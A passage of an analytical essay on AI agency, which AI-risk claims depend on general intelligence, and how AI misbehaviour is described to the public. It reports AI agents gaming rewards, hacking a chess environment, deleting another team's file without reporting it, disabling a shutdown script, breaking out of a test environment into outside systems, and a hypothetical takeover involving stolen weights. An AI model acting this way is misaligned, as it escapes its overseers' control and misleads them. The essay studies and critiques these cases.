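If they are right, every test for agency depends on assumptions. This is a problem for Barandiaran and colleagues, who want norms and boundaries that don't depend on an observer. They already admit that the modeller often has to choose whether to describe something as a change in the conditions of an interaction or as part of the interaction.

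The argument is weaker against their condition of individuality. They said that even if an observer can draw a boundary anywhere, an agent also draws one for itself, and Abel and colleagues don't discuss this. An observer may group a bacterium with the drop of water around it, but the bacterium makes and repairs its membrane, not the edge of the drop. Finding such boundaries by calculation is still hard. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, proposes looking for patterns in which every part makes every other part more probable. He notes that soap bubbles also fit this description, so the method can find individuals but can't yet tell which of them are agents.

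Verdicts about agency can depend on a frame without all being equally good. As with Orseau and colleagues' probabilities, observers who agree on a frame should reach the same verdict. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they leave open which principles for choosing are defensible and suggest predictive power as one possibility. If some frames predict better than others, that is a reason to choose them. The argument also doesn't show that language models are agents, because a biologist can adopt a frame in which only self-maintaining systems count as agents.

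### Goals that come from outside

Jaeger holds that an algorithm's goals always come from the people who supply its instructions, objectives and data, and that it therefore either acts on behalf of a real agent or does not act at all. Rehak also holds that agency requires an intention of one's own.

However, people don't choose basic drives such as hunger, fear of pain or care for their children, and a bacterium doesn't choose to stay alive. A person can choose some goals, but only based on goals she already has. For example, she may give up smoking because she wants to live longer. If she had to choose every goal, she would have nothing to base the first choice on, so agency can't require an agent to have chosen all its goals.

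Jaeger could accept this, because by a goal of one's own he means one that arises from how an organism maintains itself, whether or not the organism chose it. He could also distinguish the goals we evolved, which nobody chose, from the goals of software, which a company chose because it wanted something from the software.

But people also acquire goals that others chose for them. Suppose a girl's parents decide she will be a violinist. At first she practises because they make her. Twenty years later she practises every morning, turns down better-paid work to stay in an orchestra, and would carry on if her parents asked her to stop. It would be odd to say the goal still isn't hers. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this when they say that individuals can internalise social norms, provided success or failure then affects those individuals in some way.

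A goal's current role therefore matters more than its origin. A language-model agent's goal of repairing the invoice page is still like the girl's early practice or an errand, because the user can replace it with a single sentence. The agent sets intermediate goals for itself, such as replacing a faulty date function, but it usually drops them when the task changes.

Training can produce goals that are harder to attribute to anyone. The CoinRun program ran past the coin even though its developers had rewarded it for getting the coin, so it had learned something they didn't ask for. Jaeger says developers can encode objectives indirectly, through the data and the training method. But in this case they encoded an objective they didn't have. If causing a goal by accident counts as imposing it, then parents whose nagging makes their daughter dislike music have imposed that dislike on her.

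A goal that nobody specified isn't automatically the system's own, though. A thermostat with a bent sensor may keep a room at 30 degrees when its owner wants 20, but nobody would say the thermostat chose that temperature. The CoinRun program is a counterexample to the claim that an algorithm's goals are always the ones people give it. To show that a goal belonged to a system as music belongs to the violinist, we would need evidence that the system weighed the goal against others and kept it after the original pressure had gone. A narrow system could in principle provide that evidence.

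### Free will and consciousness

A critic might say that the violinist's goal became hers because she could have given it up, which a deterministic program can't do. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, disagrees. He says that anything has free will if it meets three conditions:

- It acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- It has more than one course of action open to it.
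- Those beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to what it does.

The second condition seems to exclude any computer whose present state fixes its next one. List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose a self-driving car is waiting at a junction, with two good routes to its destination. Many different electronic states of its computer fit that description. Each leads to exactly one turn, but some lead to the left and others to the right. Only one turn is possible given the exact electronic state, but both are possible given only that the car is waiting and has two good routes. List argues that choices belong to the less detailed level, in people as well as in machines.

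He treats causal control in a similar way. A committee member's intention to vote yes makes the difference if he wouldn't have raised his arm without that intention, and would still have raised it with the same intention in similar circumstances. The exact state of his brain is too specific to explain the vote, because he would also have raised his arm if a few neurons had fired differently.

List counts it as evidence that a system meets the conditions if we can't explain what it does without describing it as making choices. Unlike Dennett, as he is usually read, List doesn't think agency consists in the usefulness of such descriptions. He excludes thermostats and chess computers because a simple rule from each state to the next explains them at least as well. But he admits that the rule for a chess computer may have to mention what the computer is trying to maximise. He also says that a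 system might qualify if it is too complex to explain in any other practical way. AlphaGo is arguably such a system, so on his account it may have a limited kind of free will even though it can only play Go.

List considers consciousness neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. He imagines a being that has experiences but controls nothing, and another that chooses and controls its actions but experiences nothing. He prefers to define free will without assumptions about consciousness, though he accepts that the two usually occur together in animals.

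Someone who thinks agency requires consciousness would answer that List mistakes control for choice. When a woman decides whether to leave her job, the options matter to her, and she would say that this makes the decision hers. On this view, nothing matters to a system without experience, so there is nobody to make a choice. List grants that if beliefs and desires required consciousness, free will would too. He sets that possibility aside for methodological reasons, which won't persuade someone who thinks it is true.

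A defender of the view that agency requires consciousness could also use one of List's own examples. Courts don't treat harm caused by a sleepwalker as a free action, and a sleepwalker isn't fully conscious. List would say that the sleepwalker lacks the ordinary control that plans and beliefs give a person who is awake. Sleepwalkers lack both full consciousness and ordinary control, so the example can't show which of the two matters. A system with all the control and no experience would be a better test, but the two sides already disagree about whether such a system would be an agent.

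### Disputes about the word and disputes about behaviour

Part of the disagreement is only about what the word "agent" should apply to. Jaeger wants to keep it for living things and thinks "algorithm" is adequate for AI. Barandiaran and colleagues don't expect their definition to fit every legitimate use. Suppose a biologist and an engineer watch a language-model agent repair the invoice page. They agree that it tried a second repair when the first failed, that it doesn't maintain itself and that a person gave it the task. If they still disagree about whether it is an agent, they can use the terms "living agent" and "software agent" without losing any information.

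Whether the system is conscious is a separate question. It matters, even if no behaviour could answer it, because someone who mistreats a conscious system may be harming it. Searle's question about understanding may matter too. But neither question helps an engineer predict what the system will do, because Searle allows that a robot without understanding could behave just like a person, and List imagines a chooser without experience that could act as a conscious one would.

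Other disagreements do lead to different predictions. Jaeger says that machines have no drive to preserve themselves, and regards an uncontrolled general AI as extremely unlikely. Someone who defines goals by their function would expect any system with an unfinished task to have a reason to keep running, whatever it was made of. Researchers can test this by telling an agent that its server will shut down before its task is complete. The agent might leave notes for its successor, carry on as before or interfere with the shutdown. Interference would be a problem for the operator even though the agent has no metabolism.

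If all of a system's goals came from its user, a new instruction should completely replace the old goal. But when Arghal and colleagues instructed a model to reach a square on a grid, it sometimes went to fetch a key even though there was no door to open.

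## Which claims about AI risk depend on general intelligence

An AI agent that fetches a useless key in a grid world does no harm. The same kind of mistake might do a great deal of harm in a system that ran a hospital's computers, and the system wouldn't need general intelligence to make it. Other warnings about AI, such as the claim that it could overpower humanity, assume much more ability. Evidence that a system is narrow may therefore count against these warnings but not against the warning about harmful mistakes.

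### The wrong target

In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI rewarded the program for points, expecting that a high score would mean a good race. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, hitting them repeatedly while its boat crashed and caught fire, and scored about 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the race. The program learned this by trial and error and could only steer a boat in that game.

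Language-model agents find similar shortcuts in ordinary work. Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that this share ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

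We can count this as a failure without settling what the agent believed or intended. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise calls an action cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule. It uses another language model to read the agents' reasoning and actions, and treats its figures as minimums because that model may miss some cases.

High general ability doesn't seem to be what makes agents cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models available, and it cheated least. The title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, suggests that an agent that cheats on small tasks would do worse with more at stake. This is harder to tell, but there is some evidence that it might. In August, Anthropic found that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways, according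 to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

### The chess robot and its plug

At a conference in 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro warned that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. According to the transcript, Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, the warning applies to any system, whatever its design, that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. A robot whose goal is to play chess has a reason to stop people unplugging it, because it can't play while unplugged. It also has a reason to acquire energy, matter and computing power, because these help with almost any goal. On his website, Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro adds that the robot would resist anyone who tried to make it play draughts as well, because it would then play less chess.

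Suppose a robot would win 100 more games if it stayed on, but there is an even chance that its owner will unplug it tonight. If it does nothing, its expected number of wins is 50. If it locks the door to keep the owner out, which takes as long as playing two games, its expected number of wins is 98. A robot that always chooses the action with the most expected wins will lock the door, although nobody programmed it to protect itself.

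The argument that a chess robot would resist being unplugged works only if the robot's goal includes future games, it can foresee that unplugging would end them, and it has some way to prevent this, such as locking a door. A robot whose goal covers only its present game has much less reason to act. One that models only the board can't foresee the unplugging, and one that can only move chess pieces can't prevent it. AlphaGo meets none of these conditions. Even a robot that could only carry boxes around a single warehouse might meet all three, if its makers put its off switch on its map and had it plan a month's deliveries. It could then park where nobody could reach the switch.

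Competence alone doesn't guarantee that an agent knows about its off switch. Richens and colleagues proved that versatile agents contain world models, but their proof assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which isn't true if it can be permanently shut down.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post by the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the set of moves its makers gave it to search. More computing power would help it search those moves but would never lead it to consider robbing a bank. That is right about ordinary chess programs. But the post grants that a program that can act outside the game could find Omohundro's tactics, and it says people who teach chess to an armed drone shouldn't be surprised when it kills its opponent. Both sides therefore accept that the danger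 depends on which actions a system can take.

Language-model agents can routinely take actions outside the task they are given. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems, told models to win a game against Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Philip Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 never won fairly, but it hacked its environment in 88 per cent of its runs, and in one case edited the file that stored the board. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to hack in 36 per cent of its 123 runs.

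General knowledge of computers presumably helped o3 find that file. A chess program without such knowledge could learn the same trick by trial and error if its makers let it write to the disk and kept rewarding the wins. A system can therefore learn to win by acting outside the game without general knowledge, but such knowledge makes it harder for its makers to foresee every way it could do so.

Cheating at chess is different from avoiding shutdown, but Palisade also reported in 2025 that o3 sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down partway through a set of maths problems. The model may have inferred that shutdown would stop it finishing, as Omohundro's robot would, or it may just have learned to remove whatever interrupts a program. There is clearer evidence that agents go outside a task to get something that helps them complete it. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 OpenAI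 agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

An agent would need much more skill to hold out against people trying hard to stop it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled by METR, which evaluates AI models, describes this as "well beyond the agents' observed capabilities". METR made that judgement before the newest models came out, so it may no longer hold.

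### What a chess engine wants

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also use chess as their model case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, partly because it would want things that leave no room for people. They use "want" in a functional sense that doesn't require the AI to feel anything. *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the book's online supplement, explains that an AI wants something if it will "reliably steer the world toward certain sorts of outcomes", anticipating obstacles and adapting to them. In a passage that Kraus (2025) quotes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, they say that when Stockfish defends its pieces, lays traps and wins, "we'll describe it as 'wanting' to win".

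Yudkowsky and Soares allow for degrees of wanting. In *The Road to Wanting*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, a rock rolling downhill wants nothing, but an object that kept changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines would behave as though it wanted to reach the bottom. A thermostat has a little of this flexibility, but it can't learn from failure. A beaver may do better, because it can look for a different kind of twig when the ones it has turn out to be rotten and snap. Yudkowsky and Soares think evolution kept favouring such flexibility because it works against more obstacles, and they expect training to favour it for the same reason.

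In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow replies that a computer only follows instructions. If an AI seems to pursue goals, he writes, that is "a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency". He worries more about people misusing AI or trusting it too much. But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on independent agency, because a system that gets around every attempt to stop it would be a problem for its operators even if that behavior came entirely from training.

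A more damaging criticism is that chess leaves out most of what makes wanting dangerous. An earlier essay, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argued that a program that wins however its opponent moves behaves as though it had the goal of checkmate. Critics replied that the program does nothing in response if someone tips over the board, swaps two pieces or refuses to make its moves for it. They also pointed out that a system that can work out which action would produce the most of one thing may be just as able to do so for another, and needn't want either. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* makes the related complaint that the book barely argues for its assumption that nobody can soon build a smarter-than-human AI without giving it the power to pursue long-term goals.

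The critics are right about Stockfish. As the example of the ravines shows, the variety of obstacles a system can get round is what matters. Stockfish can deal with any legal reply but nothing else, and playing better would not make it more likely to defend its power supply. In Palisade's experiment, o3 played much worse chess than Stockfish but got round an obstacle that Stockfish cannot detect. In the sense that matters for risk, o3 was therefore more strongly directed towards winning.

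Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need to show that training on long tasks in the world will teach a system to get round people as well as other obstacles. This is plausible, because long projects run into difficulties that nobody listed in advance, such as a manager's objection. But developers can also train an agent to treat "stop" as the end of the job. Gray Swan's results suggest that such efforts make a difference, or at least that agents doing similar work can differ greatly in how they treat a boundary. They don't show whether the better-behaved agents would stay that way if they were much more capable.

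### Overpowering humanity

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate their fear with a story about an AI called Sable. In Kraus's summary, Sable gets past its safeguards, steals a copy of its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) and runs the copy where nobody is watching. It gains access to biology laboratories, starts a pandemic, makes itself far more intelligent, invents self-replicating microscopic factories, and covers the Earth with power plants.

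Several of these steps are specialist work. A program that could only break into computers might steal the weights, and one that could only design proteins might help to make a pathogen. But someone or something has to choose the steps, fit them together and change the plan when people fight back. If humans do that, they are using AI as a weapon, which is a serious risk but not the one in the story. To do all this alone, Sable would have to know about computer security, biology, money and persuasion, and know enough engineering to keep the electricity on without human workers. A team of narrow programs could divide the work, but the team as a whole would still need that breadth, and some part of it would need to coordinate the rest.

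This is a kind of general intelligence, but not quite the human kind, since Sable could be deaf and unable to write a decent poem. A system with the necessary breadth might still fail. Kraus argues that intelligence isn't the same as power. Companies could guard the weights better, laboratories could check who uses their services, and cheap language models could monitor everything a suspect system writes. Developing new weapons might require many slow experiments, and other AI systems might help us against it.

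Sable can also solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, when the story begins. This takes extraordinary ability in one domain, but the takeover requires ability in several.

### Whether "intelligence" keeps its meaning

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that the usual argument for this third danger trades on two meanings of "intelligence". In outline, the argument runs as follows:

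- **Premise 1:** AI may well become superintelligent, and people would then be unable to control it.
- **Premise 2:** However intelligent a system is, it could have almost any goal.
- **Conclusion:** AI of this kind might therefore cause human extinction.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named premise 2 the orthogonality thesis, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain of interest. Premise 1 relies on this general form of intelligence. But he explains premise 2 in terms of instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given end. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

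Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, premise 2 looks doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and give up bad ones, and a superintelligence should be able to do this at least as well. If both are about instrumental intelligence, premise 1 looks doubtful, because AlphaGo already has superhuman instrumental intelligence at Go but threatens nobody, since it can't consider anything beyond the board.

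To become a threat, a Go-playing system would have to consider its wider situation, as a general does when she gives up a battle to win a war. Müller and Cannon imagine an "AlphaGo+++" that can do this. People who accept the argument for AI risk expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they don't expect it to realise that some things matter more than winning at Go, a distinction Müller and Cannon call arbitrary.

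Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. An AI whose only final goal is to make paperclips might consider whether it should protect ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals would be the number of paperclips. Switching would usually mean fewer of them, so it would keep its goal. Häggström allows exceptions, such as when a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless it switches and promises a vast number of them if it does.

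He also distinguishes between being able to consider a thought and being led to accept it. AlphaGo+++ can consider the idea that killing everyone is bad. But if "bad" means fewer wins at Go, the idea is false, and a more intelligent system should be better at rejecting false ideas, whether this one or the idea that the moon is made of cheese.

This holds only if no standard of "bad" would move AlphaGo+++ regardless of its goal. Häggström admits that his reply fails if an objective morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent system can discover it, and discovering it is enough to make the system obey. He doubts that all three are true, but he can't rule it out. Someone who otherwise put the risk at 10 per cent, and gave the three assumptions a 40 per cent chance of all being true, would still put it at 6 per cent. Even this reduction assumes that the true morality requires keeping us alive.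 If pleasure were all that mattered morally, it might be right to replace us with something that enjoyed itself more.

Häggström has the stronger argument in the dispute about frames. Looking more widely for means to an end is a different ability from giving up the end, so the line that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary marks a real difference. When o3 turned from the chessboard to the file that stored it, it widened the frame a good deal, but it was still trying to win.

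Both premises can therefore use the same functional definition of intelligence, but Legg and Hutter's formula would need to change, because it counts the rewards an environment offers rather than what the system is pursuing. A better definition would measure how much a system could achieve, across a wide range of goals and situations, if it pursued those goals. Premise 1 is then the claim that AI may come to exceed us so far in this ability that we lose control of it. Premise 2 is the claim that a system with this ability could have almost any final goal. A system this capable would know a great deal about ethics, if only because it would need to predict what people will object to. Häggström's three assumptions concern whether it would care about ethics.

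People sometimes take more from the repaired argument than it shows. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes its defenders for moving from the claim that a superintelligence could have hostile goals to the assumption that it probably would. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) distinguish a weak and a strong version of the possibility claim in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. The weak version says that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in some environment. The strong version says that this holds in every environment, and the paperclip-maker that gives in to a threat is a counterexample to it.

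Häggström's reasoning also applies most directly to a system with one settled final goal by which it judges everything else. Current language models don't obviously have one, since what they seem to aim at can change with the text they are given. To show that a danger is probable and not just possible, we need to know which goals training produces, and we can't learn that from a definition of intelligence.

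### The three claims compared

| Claim | What the system needs | Does it need general intelligence? | Do current systems show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pursues the wrong target within its task | The ability to optimise for a target | No | Yes, in 0.8 to 62.8 per cent of runs in Gray Swan's tests |
| It seeks resources or avoids shutdown to serve its goal | A goal that extends into the future, a model of what shutdown would do, and actions outside the task | No, though breadth makes its methods harder to foresee | In part. Agents have broken out of tests and disabled a shutdown script, but METR had not seen any that could survive a determined effort to stop them |
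| It overpowers humanity | Goals that conflict with ours, and enough skill in many domains to carry out a long plan against opposition | Yes, in the domains that decide who is in control | No, though some have a few of the necessary skills |

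## How AI agents' misbehaviour is described to the public

On 29 August 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published what he called a "plain English" account of the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test. Within a day, many of his readers were arguing about his choice of words.

### The dispute over "civilizations"

Patel wrote that three secret AI "civilizations" had arisen at OpenAI over three months, each emerging from the ashes of the one before. Hurley's *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (2026) reports that Patel also wrote that agents "felt" time passing, "wanted" things and became giddy with excitement, and that he described the shutdown of one generation in terms of death. The Korea Times opinion column *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) adds that he compared one coordinating agent to Philip II of Macedon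 and another to Alexander the Great. Patel was explaining two detailed reports, one from OpenAI and one from METR and Redwood Research, and neither mentions civilizations.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex who studies consciousness, called the account "dangerously misleading". He thought it could distract people from OpenAI's lax containment and testing, as Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* reports. He also feared that some readers would conclude that the agents are conscious and deserve legal rights. Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who has advised the White House on AI, recommended Patel's timeline but objected that the agents are not civilizations and have no more desires than a CPU thread (a stream of instructions that a processor runs).

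Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the four scales on which AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy rating, raised a similar objection the day before Patel's post. Yudkowsky had written that the agents behaved altruistically and sacrificed themselves for the swarm. Kasirzadeh replied that people working on AI safety should be rigorous and drop loaded words such as "self-sacrificing" and "suicide".

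Her objection to "self-sacrificing" would be more precise if it defined sacrifice as giving up something one wanted to keep. By that definition, an agent that stops early to help others has sacrificed something only if it had a goal that required it to keep running. Researchers could test for such a goal by offering agents two equally good ways of helping, only one of which ends their run. If the agents chose between them at random, "sacrifice" would be the wrong word, though "cooperation" might still be right.

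Patel defended himself in an addendum. He wrote that he would call an alien species a civilization if, like these agents, it had a secret channel of communication, a hierarchy and ambitious shared plans. He saw no point in avoiding the language of intention when nobody could make sense of the behaviour without it. He also pointed out that the agents called themselves a "collective".

The agents' messages support some of his words better than others. Other agents read the messages and acted on them, so a message that sets out a plan is evidence of a plan. A message in capital letters is much weaker evidence of excitement, because a model trained on human writing has learned how excited people type.

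Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, where Kasirzadeh also works, warned of "parallel dangers of *insufficient* anthropomorphism". He thinks people who regard these systems as mere tools will expect them to be more passive and less clever than they are. An OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" made a similar argument, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the technology a tool. Hurley concludes that neither a person's employer nor whether they work in academia or industry predicts which side they take, though researchers at Anthropic seem to agree with one another more than most.

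The philosopher Raphaël Millière takes a middle position, arguing that talk of goals is justified when it yields testable predictions. The statement "the agents wanted the test answers" meets that standard. It implies that the agents would have left Hugging Face alone if the answers had already been in the test environment, and OpenAI could check this by rerunning the test with the answers included.

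"Civilization" can also pass, but it needs more evidence because it suggests that each group inherited something from the last. Researchers could delete everything one group left behind and see whether the next organises itself in the same way. If it does, the models' training explains the organisation better than inheritance does. The word also raises expectations unrelated to the evidence. Semafor's *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) observes that people chiefly associate ancient civilizations with conquest, which would make humans the people being conquered. "Giddy" does worst, because nobody has said how a giddy agent would behave differently from any other.

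Krishnan's comparison with a CPU thread has the opposite fault. It rightly reminds readers that the agents are software, but it wouldn't lead them to expect that software to try another way in when the first is blocked.

### Advice to journalists

In September the Associated Press warned journalists that "artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want, or understand," as quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*. The AP advised them to explain what a system does and how well, who built it and whom it could affect.

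The warning treats four verbs alike. "Feel" is about experience, and a journalist has no evidence that an agent has any. "Want" also has the functional sense that Yudkowsky and Soares give it. In that sense, whether an agent wanted the test answers depends on what it did, so a style guide can't settle the question in advance. A journalist who thinks that agents do want things could still follow the advice about what to explain, because it doesn't depend on the warning.

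In her Columbia Journalism Review column, Anika Collier Navaroli compares the incident to a child in her family getting onto a hotel's Wi-Fi to play a game. The child had learned on an earlier holiday that the password was a surname and a room number. Navaroli writes that nobody would say the child had escaped containment or attained superintelligence. The comparison makes "going rogue" sound silly, but she says the child was good at spotting patterns and had "a ton of motivation", so she too explains the behaviour by a goal.

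Two other writers also object to "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) says the word makes good clickbait but obscures important issues. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, objects to its use for incidents OpenAI disclosed in September, in which agents got into outside databases. A rogue disobeys, but as far as Higgins can tell, nothing had restricted these agents from doing what they did. If so, calling them "rogue" wrongly implies that OpenAI had safeguards against it. Higgins also says that AI can't take independent actions at all, which is hard to reconcile with agents that did things OpenAI hadn't predicted.

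In *These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They're Human*, an essay in The New York Times, Weatherby (2026) criticises how AI researchers explain misbehaviour. Anthropic's researchers had compared models that learn to cheat with Edmund in *King Lear*, who is called base and decides to act that way. Weatherby asks why experts talk about programs as if they had souls. He does accept that people can say a dog loves them, or address a chatbot as "you", without misleading anyone.

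The comparison with Edmund makes a prediction that researchers can test without believing that the model has a soul. If a model misbehaves more widely because it has come to treat itself as a cheat, then telling it during training that a shortcut is allowed should stop the misbehaviour from spreading, even though the model still takes the shortcut. If the misbehaviour spreads anyway, the explanation is wrong.

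Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of 'Radical Intentionalists'*, often asks what a model is trying to do and finds the question useful. His "radical intentionalists" are people in the industry who explain a model's behaviour only by what it is trying to do, and who say that models are "grown, not built". He wants them to use Dennett's design stance as well, and ask where the "trying" came from. Designers don't control every output, but they set the range of possible outputs and decide when a model may act. Salvaggio also criticises people who use the design stance alone, because a machine whose text opens applications and runs code has acted in the world whether or not it intended anything.

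Many of these objections are about what wording does to readers. That is a matter of fact, and psychologists have tested some of it.

### Whether agentive wording shifts blame from companies

Salvaggio says that leaving out the designers moves accountability from them to the machine. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* makes a similar claim about legislation in which tools "make" consequential decisions. The economist Christian Catalini wrote that the agents "did not want to sacrifice themselves" and that people should look instead at the labs' incentive to put speed before security.

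Wording affects how much people are blamed for harm they cause. In an experiment that Petersen and Almor describe, some participants read that Mrs Smith "toppled the candle" and set fire to a tablecloth, while others read that "the candle toppled". The first group blamed her more and thought she should pay more, and another team has since replicated the result.

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested the same thing with a chatbot. They had 122 American students read about "Dr. A.I.", whose dangerous remedy put several people in hospital and led to a death. In one version Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the remedy, and in the other the remedy "was generated by Dr A.I." The students then rated the responsibility of the chatbot, the company and the patients separately, from 1 to 100.

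| Average responsibility | AI as agent | AI as instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The averages don't support the idea that agentive wording protects companies. If anything, students held the company slightly more responsible when the wording was agentive. Petersen and Almor argue that the averages are not very informative because so many students answered 0, 50 or 100. In their statistical models, which also accounted for each student's experience with AI, agentive wording lowered the responsibility assigned to the company (p = 0.036) and raised the responsibility assigned to the AI among students with little experience (p = 0.032).

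That is weak evidence. The medians also hardly differ, so the finding depends on the choice of model, and the sample was small. The two versions differ in content as well as grammar, since only the first calls the advice an error and only the second mentions "the company's data". In a later dissertation, Petersen (2025) found that agentive wording can raise the responsibility people assign to AI for good outcomes as well as bad ones.

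There is better evidence that wording shifts responsibility from one person to another. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) was prompted by a portrait that Christie's advertised as the creation of an algorithm and sold for $432,500. Two groups of participants read about how such a picture was made, one with the AI described as a tool that an artist used and the other with it described as an AI artist. The published statistics imply about 320 participants.

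The group that read about an AI artist assigned the AI more responsibility, by about 0.3 of a standard deviation. They assigned less to the human artist and more to the technologist who had written the learning algorithm, by a little under 0.4 of a standard deviation each. The shifts were larger when they divided up $400,000 in payments or fines, at about 0.6 of a standard deviation for the artist and 0.5 for the technologist.

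So the person who used the system lost credit and the person who built it gained some. If this carries over to the Hugging Face incident, agentive wording might increase the blame on OpenAI, which both built and ran the agents. But the study was about a picture, which is very different from a break-in. Epstein and colleagues also admit that the AI artist in their story both behaved more independently and was described in more human terms, so they can't tell which made the difference.

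Results also depend on how researchers ask about blame. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* summarises a study by Joo of cases where the AI seemed to have a human-like mind. Participants who had to divide blame among the parties tended to give the company less, but those who rated each party separately did not. This is partly arithmetic, since someone who gives the AI 20 of 100 points has only 80 left for everyone else, while someone who rates each party separately can give the AI 20 and the company 100.

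Courts sometimes have to divide fault into shares, so the share given to an AI system can matter. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each, drawn from four: a faked kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks on both cases, 36 per cent gave the AI system some of the fault at least once. One juror gave 65 per cent to a system that had deleted files without asking, and put no separate blame on the company that deployed it, which is what the critics fear. Another gave the system 35 per cent but noted that it could only do what the company's settings allowed.

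Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that the AI was not a legal person and couldn't be at fault. Three jurors had started with the same shares in the manuscript case, and each dealt with the AI's 15 per cent differently:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| First juror, afterwards | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second juror, afterwards | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
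| Third juror, afterwards | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The first juror moved the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. The second scaled up everyone's share in proportion. The third reduced the company's share and more than doubled the victim's. In 73 per cent of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user instead of the company. In 27 per cent, the victim or the user got more than proportional scaling would have given them.

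Nguyen and colleagues didn't vary the wording, so they can't show that agentive language contributed to their results. But the results suggest that it may not be enough to stop describing AI as the culprit, because people who can no longer blame the machine may blame the person who was using it.

The jurors also didn't need to think of AI as human to blame it. At the end, they rated how far the AI systems they use can plan, control themselves and feel pain or pleasure. Two-thirds gave the lowest score for both pain and pleasure. The correlation between these ratings and blame was about 0.1, and could easily be zero.

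Other experiments test whether people judge machines by different standards from humans. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, told 513 Americans about "Jarvis", who manages a potato farm and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. In different versions, Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. Participants thought the action about equally wrong whoever Jarvis was (p = 0.758). Whether Jarvis knew made a large difference, accounting for about 19 per cent of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, and the effect was much the same for all three. Nguyen and colleagues summarise the results for blame as "relatively similar" across the three.

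This suggests that "knew" is a more loaded word than "agent". A report that OpenAI's agents knew they were breaking a rule will probably make readers judge them more harshly, so a journalist should have evidence that they knew, such as a message in which an agent mentions the rule. But Stuart and Kneer asked only about Jarvis, so their results don't show whether judging a robot more harshly makes people blame its owner less.

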